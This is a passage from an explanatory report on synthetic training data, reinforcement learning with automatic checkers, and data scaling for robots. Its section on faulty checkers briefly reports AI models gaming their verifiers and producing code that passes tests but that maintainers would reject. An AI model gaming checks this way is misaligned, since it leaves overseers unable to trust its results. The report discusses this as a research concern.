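| New data joins old | 1 | 1.25 | 1.46 | 1.55 | 1.63 |

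When new data replaces old, each round's random error passes to the next model in full, on top of all the earlier errors. When data accumulates, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the total, so its error has a weight of 1/i and adds 1/i² to the squared error. These contributions, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never add up to more than π²/6, or about 1.64. The middle row tests whether the amount of data alone explains the result. More synthetic data slows the damage, but without the original data the error still grows without limit.

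The two papers' results are compatible because they make different assumptions about old data. Shumailov and colleagues' test with 10% of the original text also supports this. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes collapse to progressively losing information about the real data, which developers can prevent by keeping old data or regularly adding new real data. Nine in ten pages in the Pew sample showed no significant signs of AI authorship, so the web is currently much closer to accumulation than to replacement.

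Accumulation does not prevent all damage. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments with images of faces, the error still rose slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. In the linear model, the error never falls below its first-round value. Keeping the original data limits the damage, but models learn nothing new from imitations of that data.

### What happens when developers choose the mixture

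Developers select and shape synthetic text, so it might be much more useful than the text in the collapse experiments. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They mixed ordinary web text with text from a 7-billion-parameter model. Web text rewritten by that model was no better on its own than ordinary web text. But when the data budget was large, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone.

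Textbooks that the generator wrote from scratch did notably worse when used alone. When they made up a third of the training data, a model with 1 billion parameters took about 20 billion tokens to overtake one trained only on web text. This fits the idea that rewriting works because the facts still come from people.

In a finer search, a mix with about 30% rewritten text worked best. Kang and colleagues also compared generators of different sizes. One with 8 billion parameters produced better training text than one with 3 billion. One with 70 billion was no better than the 8-billion-parameter generator, and its encyclopedia-style rewrites were worse. If this held in general, better models would not necessarily produce better training text. However, the models trained on the text in this comparison had only 1 billion parameters and 5 billion training tokens, and larger models might benefit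 more from a better generator.

Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, studied a narrower use, teaching mathematics to pretrained models. Their system combines concepts from different web pages about mathematics into new questions and has a language model write the answers. After training on 4.5 billion tokens of this material, a model with 8 billion parameters solved 71.3% of the problems in the MATH benchmark, and one with 3 billion solved 60.0%. Curves fitted to results from smaller amounts of data had predicted these scores accurately.

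The same curves predict that gains will diminish beyond about 300 billion tokens. The larger model would solve 81.6% of the problems at that point and only 83.2% after 4 trillion tokens. But 300 billion is 67 times the largest amount that Qin, Dong and colleagues tested. Their curves also predict that the smaller model will overtake the larger one by 1 trillion tokens, which is hard to believe and suggests that the extrapolation extends too far beyond the data.

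### Does rewriting still help large models?

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured how much a repeated or reworded token is worth compared with a fresh one. They trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters and fitted this formula:

effective text = D[1 + R*(1 − e^(−r/R*))]

Here D is the amount of fresh text and r is the number of derived tokens per fresh token. The effective text cannot exceed D(1 + R*), however large r becomes. R* is smaller for larger models and for models with more fresh text per parameter. At 20 fresh tokens per parameter, the fitted constants imply that unlimited rewording adds about 70% to the effective text of a model with 600 million parameters, but only about 3% for one with 7 billion. The 3% figure is an extrapolation to a model more than ten times larger than any trained in the study.

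An experiment from October 2026 seems to contradict it. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues trained a 22-billion-parameter model on a mixture in which 32% of the tokens were rewrites by another model. Its error on a broad collection of text was 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for the same model trained on human text alone. (Bits per byte, like loss, measures how badly a model predicts text.) The model trained on the mixture also predicted 10 of the 16 kinds of text in the collection better than the rewriter did, despite using only a tenth as much training compute.

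Roberts and colleagues include the cost of rewriting in their budgets, which the earlier studies had left out:

total compute = 6ND + 4N_r RD

N and D are the new model's parameter and training token counts, N_r is the rewriter's parameter count, and R is the share of tokens that are rewritten. The best R for general text rose from under 10% to 32% as the compute budget grew about 3,000-fold, partly because the rewriter stayed the same size and so used a smaller share of the total compute.

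The result is less of a contradiction than it seems, because the rewriter was partly passing on what it had learned from its own training data, which contained far more computer code than the human text in the experiment. Code was one of the 16 kinds of text but accounted for a third of the average improvement. On Wikipedia text, where the rewriter had less of an advantage, the error fell by only about 1%. The gains were also smaller when Roberts and colleagues started from a different collection of human text. They take this as a sign that good text benefits less from rewriting.

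Their other experiment mostly did without a stronger model. They trained a model on 5 billion tokens of human text, taught it to rewrite documents using 1,000 examples from a stronger model, and had it rewrite the whole collection. Then they trained a new model of the same size on both the originals and the rewrites. At every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, the new model beat the best model trained only on the originals, however many times that model had repeated them. For the largest size, the best share of rewrites in the training data rose from 13% when the compute budget allowed three passes over the originals to 71% when it allowed 24.

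Apart from those 1,000 documents, the new model had no facts to learn from beyond those in the human text, yet it still learned more. This is the best evidence in these studies that models can improve by training on their own writing. But the comparison was with plain repetition, and developers have other ways to get more from a small collection of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* combined larger models with ensembles, which pool the predictions of several models, and estimated that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to do equally well. That experiment used only 200 million tokens, so the figure may not hold for leading models.

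### What developers disclose

Developers of open models have published the most about synthetic text. Roberts and colleagues call rewritten text a standard ingredient of pretraining datasets and list several public datasets that contain it. According to Kang and colleagues, Microsoft pioneered textbook-style data with its Phi models. Phi-4's developers argued that such data especially improves reasoning, but acknowledged that it can leave a model with weaker factual knowledge. Meta has described a separate training stage for Llama 4 that uses synthetic reasoning data.

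The best shares of synthetic text in these experiments, around 30% for general text, don't show how much the leading companies use. Neither Kang and colleagues nor Roberts and colleagues give the share in any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Kang and colleagues had the impression in 2025 that the largest models relied on synthetic text less than small ones did.

### A delay or a loop?

If developers' demand for text grows 2.4-fold a year, a method that makes the same stock of text m times as useful postpones the shortage by ln m/ln 2.4 years. A fivefold gain postpones it by 1.8 years and a tenfold gain by 2.6. The speed-up that Kang and colleagues found would postpone it by about that long if it held for leading models and applied fully to human text. The true delay is probably shorter, because Villalobos and colleagues had already counted the benefit of repeating text, and rewriting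 partly replaces repetition.

A gain of this kind can still speed up progress while developers adopt it. OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* describes a small-scale study of open training methods from 2019 to 2025 that attributes most pretraining progress to data. Better data also includes better filtering, so synthetic text may account for only part of that progress.

Progress would compound only if a model trained on rewrites could write new ones that helped its successor about as much. The ceiling that Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis found is evidence against this, as is the 70-billion-parameter generator's failure to improve on the smaller one. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran many rounds, but their models only imitated earlier data, so the experiment was unlikely to reveal a compounding gain. Kang and colleagues tested only one round, as did Roberts and colleagues.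 A direct test would run Roberts and colleagues' self-rewriting experiment for several rounds and check whether the second and third add as much as the first.

Until someone does that, the evidence favours a one-off gain in data efficiency that delays the limit by a few years at most. A lasting loop would probably need a steady supply of information from outside the model, such as answers a computer can check, experimental results, or records of how people use AI. Shumailov and colleagues expect data about genuine human interactions to become more valuable as machine-made text spreads.

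## Can models generate their own training by trial and checking?

A checker can supply the outside information that a model's own writing lacks. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts each problem many times and an automatic checker scores every attempt. This requires problems and a way to check answers, but nobody has to write the solutions.

### What checking adds

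Suppose a model answers 10% of a set of questions correctly. If developers train it on all its answers, 90% of the training text is wrong, and there is no reason to expect it to improve. If they keep only the answers that pass a reliable check, all the training text is right. The model wrote the text, but the checker determined which answers to keep. This is useful because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. A computer can run a program's tests in seconds, however long the program took to write.

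Many developers use a method called GRPO, which compares a group of attempts at the same problem. Each attempt gets a score

A = (r − r̄)/σ

where r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, r̄ is the group's average and σ is its standard deviation. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success scores 1.7 and each failure −0.6. A lone success among 16 scores 3.9, so rare successes have a strong influence. But if every attempt fails, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. As Cai, Fang and colleagues point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), this leaves out the very problems that would extend the model's abilities most.

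If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate per attempt | 16 attempts | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 15% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001% | 0.016% | 0.1% | 9.5% |

With 100 attempts per problem, a model that succeeds on 1% of attempts solves 63% of the problems, but one that succeeds on 0.001% solves only 0.1%. Reaching 63% at the lower rate takes 100,000 attempts per problem. The loop can therefore compound only if practice on problems the model can already sometimes solve also helps it with harder ones. If training raised the success rate on the hardest problems from 0.001% to 1%, the model would solve 63% of them in the next round with the same 100 attempts per problem.

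### From Go to machine-checked mathematics

The loop has compounded most clearly in board games. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go from its rules alone by playing against itself, and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Self-play has two advantages that most tasks lack: the rules determine the winner without error, and the opponent improves as fast as the player, so the games are never too easy or too hard.

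A language model cannot learn this way from scratch. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a language model has so many possible outputs that an untrained one would almost never earn a reward. Developers therefore begin with a pretrained model. In STaR, a method from 2022, a language model wrote out its reasoning, trained on the reasoning that had led to correct answers, and repeated the process. When its answer was wrong, it was given the correct answer and tried to write reasoning that led to it. On a test of common-sense questions, it performed about as well as a model 30 times larger.

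DeepSeek-R1, released by a Chinese company in January 2025, applied the idea on a much larger scale. According to *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026), its checker gave one reward for a correct final answer and another for the right format, but did not score the reasoning that led to the answer. The model still developed habits such as checking its own work. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the reinforcement learning for a version called R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours, only 3.75% of its pretraining compute.

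DeepSeek still needed a collection of problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), the model also invents the problems. It proposes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to obtain the output. The model then practises working out the output from the input, an input from the output, or the program from examples of both. The resulting model outperformed similar ones that had practised on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. "Zero" refers only to the problems, because the model was first pretrained on human text.

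Mathematics allows unusually strict checking because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned by searching for Lean proofs. Nature Asia reports that the system first translated 80 million mathematical statements into Lean for practice. For the hardest problems, it also generated millions of variants and learned from those before answering. Together with a geometry system, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

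By October 2026, models were producing research. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* released a large set of new results from an internal model. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) counts 722 papers, about 45% of which came with Lean code. Mathematicians have since withdrawn three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error. These results show that models can find proofs that no human text contains. A later model could train on such proofs, though the results do not show how much that would help.

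### New abilities or better use of old ones?

For the loop to compound, each round has to bring new problems within reach. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 attempts per problem solved about 9% more problems before training than after.

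Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves problem A on 20% of attempts and problem B on 2%. Training raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero, so the average success rate rises from 11% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model could solve only A.

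Yue and colleagues found further signs that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. On a set of contest problems, the trained model solved almost nothing that the original could not. The original model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. Training on solutions written by a stronger model did expand the range of problems a model could solve.

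One objection is that a model given many attempts can get the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME, a mathematics contest often used in these studies, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts a success only if the reasoning is also correct, and concludes that reinforcement learning promotes correct reasoning. But guessing cannot explain the whole result. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems and usually found at least one with valid reasoning. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

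Another reply is that the training was too short. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that training first concentrates on solutions the model already favours, which can narrow its range, and later explores more widely. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give an example in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a programming language for factory puzzles based on an old computer game, so that the model could not have seen solutions during pretraining. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

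Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because the model produced no full solutions to reinforce. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, which moved the model slightly closer to full solutions. When they switched back to rewarding only full solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps and then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%.

The original model's true success rate may not have been zero. If there were 100 puzzles, 12,800 failures would be consistent with any rate below about 0.02%. But turning such a rare solution into a reliable one is, for all practical purposes, a new ability, and compounding requires that kind of improvement.

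Experiments by Shen and colleagues in 2026 suggest that both sides are right, but about different problems. They trained small models on human chess games and then on puzzles with known solutions. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it raised some correct moves from below 5% probability into the model's top three choices, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

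Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found a similar split in larger models. After practice in mathematics, one model solved fewer contest problems in 1,024 attempts, but its score on a planning puzzle with a very low initial success rate rose from 34% to 51%. The trained model also used fewer strategies per question (2.66, down from 3.24), yet 12.7% of its answers used one that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts. Many of these strategies may have been rare rather than new, since a strategy that the original model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

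Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (*Select and Improve*, 2026) ran a more controlled experiment. They taught versions of a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards or both. After reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, the models that knew one method levelled off at about 60% and 50%. The model that knew both reached at least 95%, mainly by learning which method suited which puzzle, and no new method appeared.

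A model can learn to solve more problems if it gets a few solutions from a stronger model. Cai and colleagues found problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, and had a stronger model write solutions to 20 of them before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. The share of problems solved in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The leading model has no stronger model to learn from, so it would have to rely on partial credit, easier versions of the problem, or people.

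### The S-curve of a single training run

Khatri and colleagues measured how far one run of reinforcement learning can go. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters, and fitted an S-curve to its success rate on new mathematics problems:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, A the ceiling, C the compute used and C_mid the compute that produces half of the possible gain. B determines how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, training with ten times C_mid achieves 91% of the possible gain, and another tenfold increase adds only 8 percentage points. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run closely predicted the results of the next 50,000.

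Their best method had a ceiling of 61%, so the curve would flatten well before a perfect score. But the ceiling depends on the method, and calculating the network's last layer with greater numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%. It also helps to use a larger model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey updated since, notes that a larger model in the same study overtook the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. A plateau in one training run therefore does not imply that the whole field is flattening.

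Other groups fit a straight line against the logarithm of compute instead. Cheng and colleagues found that the straight line and the S-curve fitted almost equally well over the first 200 training steps. When they continued to step 350, the results of a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while those of a model also trained on programming flattened as the S-curve predicted.

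For trial and checking as a whole, the link to pretraining may matter more than the choice of curve. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, models that were pretrained on more human games gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. Trial and checking therefore makes better use of good pretraining data but still needs it.

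### How much does a model learn from each attempt?

In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning uses compute extremely inefficiently. He measures the information available to the model in bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Pretraining offers about three bits per token. A pass-or-fail check offers at most one bit for a whole attempt, and less when the result is predictable. At a 1% success rate, the average is 0.08 bits.

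An attempt at a contest problem takes more than 10,000 tokens, and Ord guesses that a task that takes a person an hour or two uses about a million. Pretraining would then offer 30,000 to 3 million times as much information per token as trial and checking. Ord acknowledges that this compares the most a model could learn, not what it does learn. Bits also differ in value, since it is usually worth knowing whether a solution works but not the exact wording of a stranger's comment on a website.

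A constant handicap would also shift the curve of performance against compute without making it shallower. The slope falls only if training yields less information per unit of compute as it continues. That could happen as models take on longer tasks, because each verdict then requires more tokens.

Ord's second argument, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, uses OpenAI's published charts. Ord reads from them that 100 times as much thinking time raised a contest score from about 20% to 80%, and estimates that the same gain would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to the total cost of training because it accounted for so little of that cost. If it rises from 1% to 10% of the cost of pretraining, the total grows by only 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord thought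 xAI's Grok 4 had reached parity with pretraining in July 2025 and that other companies were close, so perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase remained after GPT-5.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence is thin, because OpenAI's charts show few points and have no numbers on the compute axis. Better methods can also change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best method improved more than twice as fast as standard GRPO, although at much smaller scales than OpenAI's. Epoch AI adds that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks they could not have done before, however long they thought.

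Progress since then favours Epoch AI's side of the argument. METR's time horizon has kept growing rapidly since GPT-5, with no sign of the expected slowdown. But we can't tell from this record how much of the growth came from reinforcement learning rather than other improvements. Ord may have been right about the returns from repeating the methods of 2025 but wrong to expect companies to keep using them.

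### The supply of problems

A model that practises needs an environment, which consists of tasks, tools to attempt them and a checker. Problems become less useful for training as the model improves. If it succeeds on 99% of attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains a failure only 15% of the time, and the other groups provide no training signal. Developers therefore need a steady supply of hard problems that the model can sometimes solve. Epoch AI thinks that better and more varied environments account for much of the likely progress in reinforcement learning since OpenAI's o3.

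Software can make new problems from old ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) chains two problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. A model with 30 billion parameters averaged 78% on chains of three problems after practising on chains of two, compared with 58% after practising on single problems. Chaining produces an almost unlimited number of problems, but they all combine skills the original collection already covered.

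Translating ordinary mathematical writing into Lean also enlarges the supply of training problems, because a computer can check statements written in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November 2026 that AI's ability to do this was changing mathematics. Most work can't be translated this way, and on a task that takes a person a week, the model may have to work for a long time to get a single result marked right or wrong.

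### When the checker is wrong

A model learns whatever passes the check, including mistakes. If a share p of attempts are correct, and the checker passes all of those plus a share f of the incorrect ones, the share of passing attempts that are correct is p/(p + (1 − p)f).

| Success rate per attempt | Checker passes 1% of failures | Checker passes 0.01% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 99.99% |
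| 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 9% |

A checker that wrongly passes 1% of failures works well on problems the model solves half the time. On the hardest problems, which the model almost never solves, 999 out of every 1,000 passes would be false. Training on those passes makes the errors worse, because it reinforces whatever trick got past the checker. The hardest problems matter most for compounding progress, so they need the most reliable checkers.

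Automatic checkers are harder to fool than human or AI judges, but they can still be fooled. *Eureka* (2026), which describes a service for producing Lean proofs, cites research on models that game their verifiers. Even Lean had a bug in the core program that decides whether a proof is valid. A valid Lean proof can also prove a different statement from the one in the accompanying paper. Xena describes Lean code as an important signal but recommends further tests when AI wrote it, and reports that nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's papers.

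Software tests leave more room for error because they check only what somebody thought to test. If developers rewarded models only for passing tests, they would also be training them to write code like the code in METR's study that passed its tests but that maintainers would have rejected.

### Tasks without a checker

Training by trial and checking would matter far more if practice on checkable problems also improved other work. So far, it has done so unevenly. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, and on many unrelated tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding programming problems helped with programming but not with everything else.

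Skills learned separately do not always combine, even within mathematics. In *OMEGA* (2025), practice raised one model's score on pattern-matching problems from 6% to 22%, but practising two skills separately did not reliably help with problems that needed both. Success stayed near zero on most problems that required a new kind of strategy. Sun and colleagues got better results combining skills in programming, but their models also struggled when a task required an unfamiliar approach.

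Ord expects this pattern to become more common. Pretraining covers every subject people write about, so a model improves at many things its developers never considered. Reinforcement learning improves a model's performance on the tasks developers choose. If he is right, companies could keep raising scores on selected subjects while general ability grows more slowly, which would fit the weaker results on tasks that depend on judgement.

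Researchers are trying to train models without a strict checker. *SARL* (2026) calls the dependence on checkable answers a bottleneck and rewards the structure of a model's reasoning instead. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) uses the model itself to judge how well its answer agrees with a reference answer, which allows partial credit where no simple rule can compare the two. This extends training by trial and checking to tasks such as explaining science, but only where someone has already supplied a good answer.

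## Are robots improving at an accelerating rate?

Robots can also learn by trying things and checking the results, but their trials run in real time. Ten thousand one-minute attempts would take one robot about a week, and somebody would have to put the objects back after each one. A company can speed this up only by running more robots. A wrong movement can also break the object, the robot or someone's hand, whereas a language model's wrong proof wastes only a little electricity.

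Imitating recorded movements avoids much of this trial and error, but few recordings exist. Language models could learn from trillions of words on the web, but there is no comparable archive of the motor commands behind everyday physical work. *GR00T N1* (2025), NVIDIA's account of its model for humanoid robots, describes existing recordings as "data islands", because robots differ in their joints, sensors and controls. Moving a skill from one robot body to another "remains incredibly difficult", according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026).

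### The 100,000-year gap

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), the roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model, a language model that also interprets images. The largest set of recordings from robots under human remote control held about one year of data, which many people and robots had collected in under a year. At that rate, collecting as much robot data would take about 100,000 years.

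The calculation shows the size of the gap, but it is a poor forecast because it assumes that data grows linearly. If collection started at one year of data per year and doubled annually, the total would pass 100,000 years in the seventeenth year. Companies already collect data much faster than Goldberg assumed. In November 2025, the start-up Generalist AI announced GEN-0, a robot model trained on 270,000 hours (31 years) of real manipulation, and said it was adding 10,000 hours a week. That narrowed the gap to about 3,200-fold. Closing the rest at a constant 10,000 hours a week would still take about 1,700 years.

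Robots may need far less data than language models, since they can start from a model already trained on web data. Goldberg's own solution is to put robots to work on narrow jobs and record what they do. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. That is far more than the one-year dataset, but it comes from one kind of job, and a general-purpose robot needs variety. To make robots reliable enough to sell, Goldberg combines learned models with conventional engineering, which lets developers test and repair each module separately.

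According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang expect large-scale training to produce humanoid surgeons, factory workers and butlers within a few years. Goldberg agrees that general-purpose robots trained mainly on data will eventually succeed, so he disagrees with Musk and Huang mostly about how soon.

### From images and instructions to movements

Most leading robot companies now build on vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and produce motor commands. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) explains how Google made the first, RT-2, in 2023. People steered 13 robots through more than 130,000 demonstrations over 17 months. Google then trained a vision-language model to answer each image and instruction with a string of numbers that set the gripper's position, angle and opening.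 The robot moved a few inches, took a new picture and repeated the cycle, often dozens of times per task.

RT-2 could move a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, although she did not appear in the robot data. The model had learned what she looked like from the web and how to move a can from the demonstrations. This is the best reason to think that robots need less than 100,000 years of movement data. But the largest version of RT-2 was too slow for many tasks. It produced only one to three commands a second, as Kai Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

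GR00T N1 gains speed by splitting the work between two networks. A vision-language model interprets the scene ten times a second, and another network produces 120 commands a second. It calculates 16 commands at a time in 64 milliseconds. The robot takes 133 milliseconds to carry them out, so the next batch is ready before the robot finishes the current one.

To train the second network, NVIDIA mixes recorded movements with random noise:

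A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

A is the recorded sequence of commands, ε is the noise, and τ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the recording). The network takes in the mixture, the robot's joint positions and the interpreted scene, and learns which way to change the mixture to bring it closer to the recording. In use, it starts from pure noise and reaches a movement in four steps. This method can settle on one of several good movements, whereas averaging a reach around the left of a cup with a reach around the right would knock the cup over.

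### Four sources of training data

NVIDIA's best-matched data came from people who steered its humanoid robot while wearing trackers on their wrists and hands. These recordings contain exact commands, but every hour of data takes at least an hour of skilled work.

Video of people is far more plentiful than robot data. Goldberg estimates that YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of it, but video contains no motor commands. NVIDIA therefore trained a network to compare a frame with a later one and compress the change into a code. An arm moving left gets a similar code whether it belongs to a person or a robot, so the robot model can learn from both. The codes are approximate, and Goldberg doubts that anyone will soon recover finger movements from two-dimensional video precisely enough for reliable manipulation.

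For simulation, NVIDIA starts with a few dozen human demonstrations and uses software to generate many more from them. The software cuts each demonstration into segments that involve one object, such as reaching for a cup. It places the objects somewhere new, shifts each segment to match, and joins the segments with smooth movements. The simulated robot then performs the whole sequence, and the software keeps it only if the simulator's automatic check, similar to a test suite for code, shows that the task succeeded.

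The fourth source is model-generated video. NVIDIA further trained video models on its 88 hours of recordings, then gave them a starting image and a new instruction, such as moving a different object. A language model suggested feasible instructions and discarded videos that did not follow them. Another network estimated the commands that would have produced the movements in the remaining videos.

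| Source | Hours of data for GR00T N1 | What NVIDIA needed |
|---|---|---|
| People steering its humanoid | 88 | At least 88 hours of human work |
| Simulation | 6,500 | A small set of demonstrations and 11 hours of computing |
| Generated video | 827 | The 88 hours of recordings and about 105,000 GPU-hours |

Simulation was therefore about 590 times faster than real time. Generating video took much more computation, roughly twice as many GPU-hours as training GR00T N1, though on less powerful chips. Video models can depict events that are hard to simulate, such as small parts spilling from a cup.

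When NVIDIA launched the model, it said that adding synthetic data to the real data had improved performance by 40%. On the physical robot, the pretrained model scored 76.6% on a task that required passing an object from one hand to the other, and 73.3% on placing unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar containers. Each figure comes from only 15 attempts. The robot succeeded in 11 attempts at the second task, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 89%.

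More hours of data do not necessarily give a robot more skills. The 540,000 simulated demonstrations used in pretraining all involve moving objects between containers, in 54 combinations. *DreamGen* (2025) tested whether a robot could learn new behaviours from generated video. Its video model trained on 2,884 recordings of a humanoid picking up and putting down objects, then produced 50 videos of each of 14 other behaviours. GR00T N1 trained on these videos alone, and its success rate rose from 11.2% to 43.2%. The video model had already trained on a great deal of internet video, so the method probably transfers knowledge from that footage to the robot rather than creating new knowledge.

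### Why simulated skills fail on real machines

Robots that walk or fly often learn well in simulation, but Goldberg calls simulation "notoriously unreliable" for handling objects. When a gripper touches something, surfaces bend slightly and friction depends on microscopic details that are hard to measure. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. Rivière and Denain (2026) point out in *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for Epoch AI, that a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass.

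Suppose a robot holds a 300-gram glass between two fingers. The glass stays in place if

2μF ≥ W

where F is the force from each finger, μ measures friction and W is the glass's weight, about 3 newtons. If μ is 0.5 in the simulator, the robot can learn to press with 3 newtons. If the real glass is damp and μ is 0.4, it needs 3.75 newtons, and a grip that never failed in simulation drops the glass.

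Developers can reduce this problem through domain randomisation, which means changing the simulation's friction, weights, lighting and camera position from one practice run to the next. If the friction coefficient μ ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, only a grip of 5 newtons or more succeeds every time, and that grip also holds the damp glass. The simulations don't have to copy the real world exactly, as long as their range is wide enough to include it.

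A wider range can also make the robot clumsy. If a soft fruit of the same weight bruises at 4 newtons, no single grip force is safe across the whole range, and the robot has to detect slipping and adjust. Variation also cannot prepare a robot for effects the simulator leaves out, such as how a particular cloth stretches.

General-purpose AI models now help build these simulations. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon creates digital copies of real scenes and generates thousands of varied practice runs. It also analyzes videos of failed attempts, suggests causes and tests possible fixes. Google combines the simulated runs with real demonstrations.

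### What more data buys

The clearest study of variety in training data is *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), by Lin, Hu and colleagues. They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 tests on real robots. Performance in new places and with new objects improved roughly as a power law in the number of training environments and objects. Beyond a certain point, more demonstrations in the same place added little. Four people collected enough varied data in one afternoon for about 90% success on two tasks in unfamiliar surroundings.

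Generalist AI reported a similar law for GEN-0 on a much larger scale, with prediction error on later tasks falling as a power of the amount of pretraining data. Its models with about 1 billion parameters stopped improving as they were given more data, while those with 7 billion or more kept improving. However, the law describes errors in predicting recorded movements, and a small error at the wrong moment can still make a task fail.

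Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, trained its π0.5 model on data from about 104 homes. Rivière and Denain report that in unfamiliar homes the model performed nearly as well as a version trained in the test homes, though it often failed on the first try. They also cite a Toyota Research Institute study in which a pretrained model matched or beat models trained for a single task on nearly all tasks.

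These results suggest that robots can improve as language models have, with diminishing returns. Robot data can grow very quickly for a while because there is so little of it to begin with. That growth would produce rapid early gains without any feedback loop, but the gains would slow once the data stopped growing so quickly.

### Current performance

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. Two models controlled Apollo 2 humanoids on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany (Gasgoo, *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate*, 2026). One kept track of the job, and the other moved the arms and hands to pick metal brackets from bins and place them in the right containers. The robots succeeded 96% of the time.

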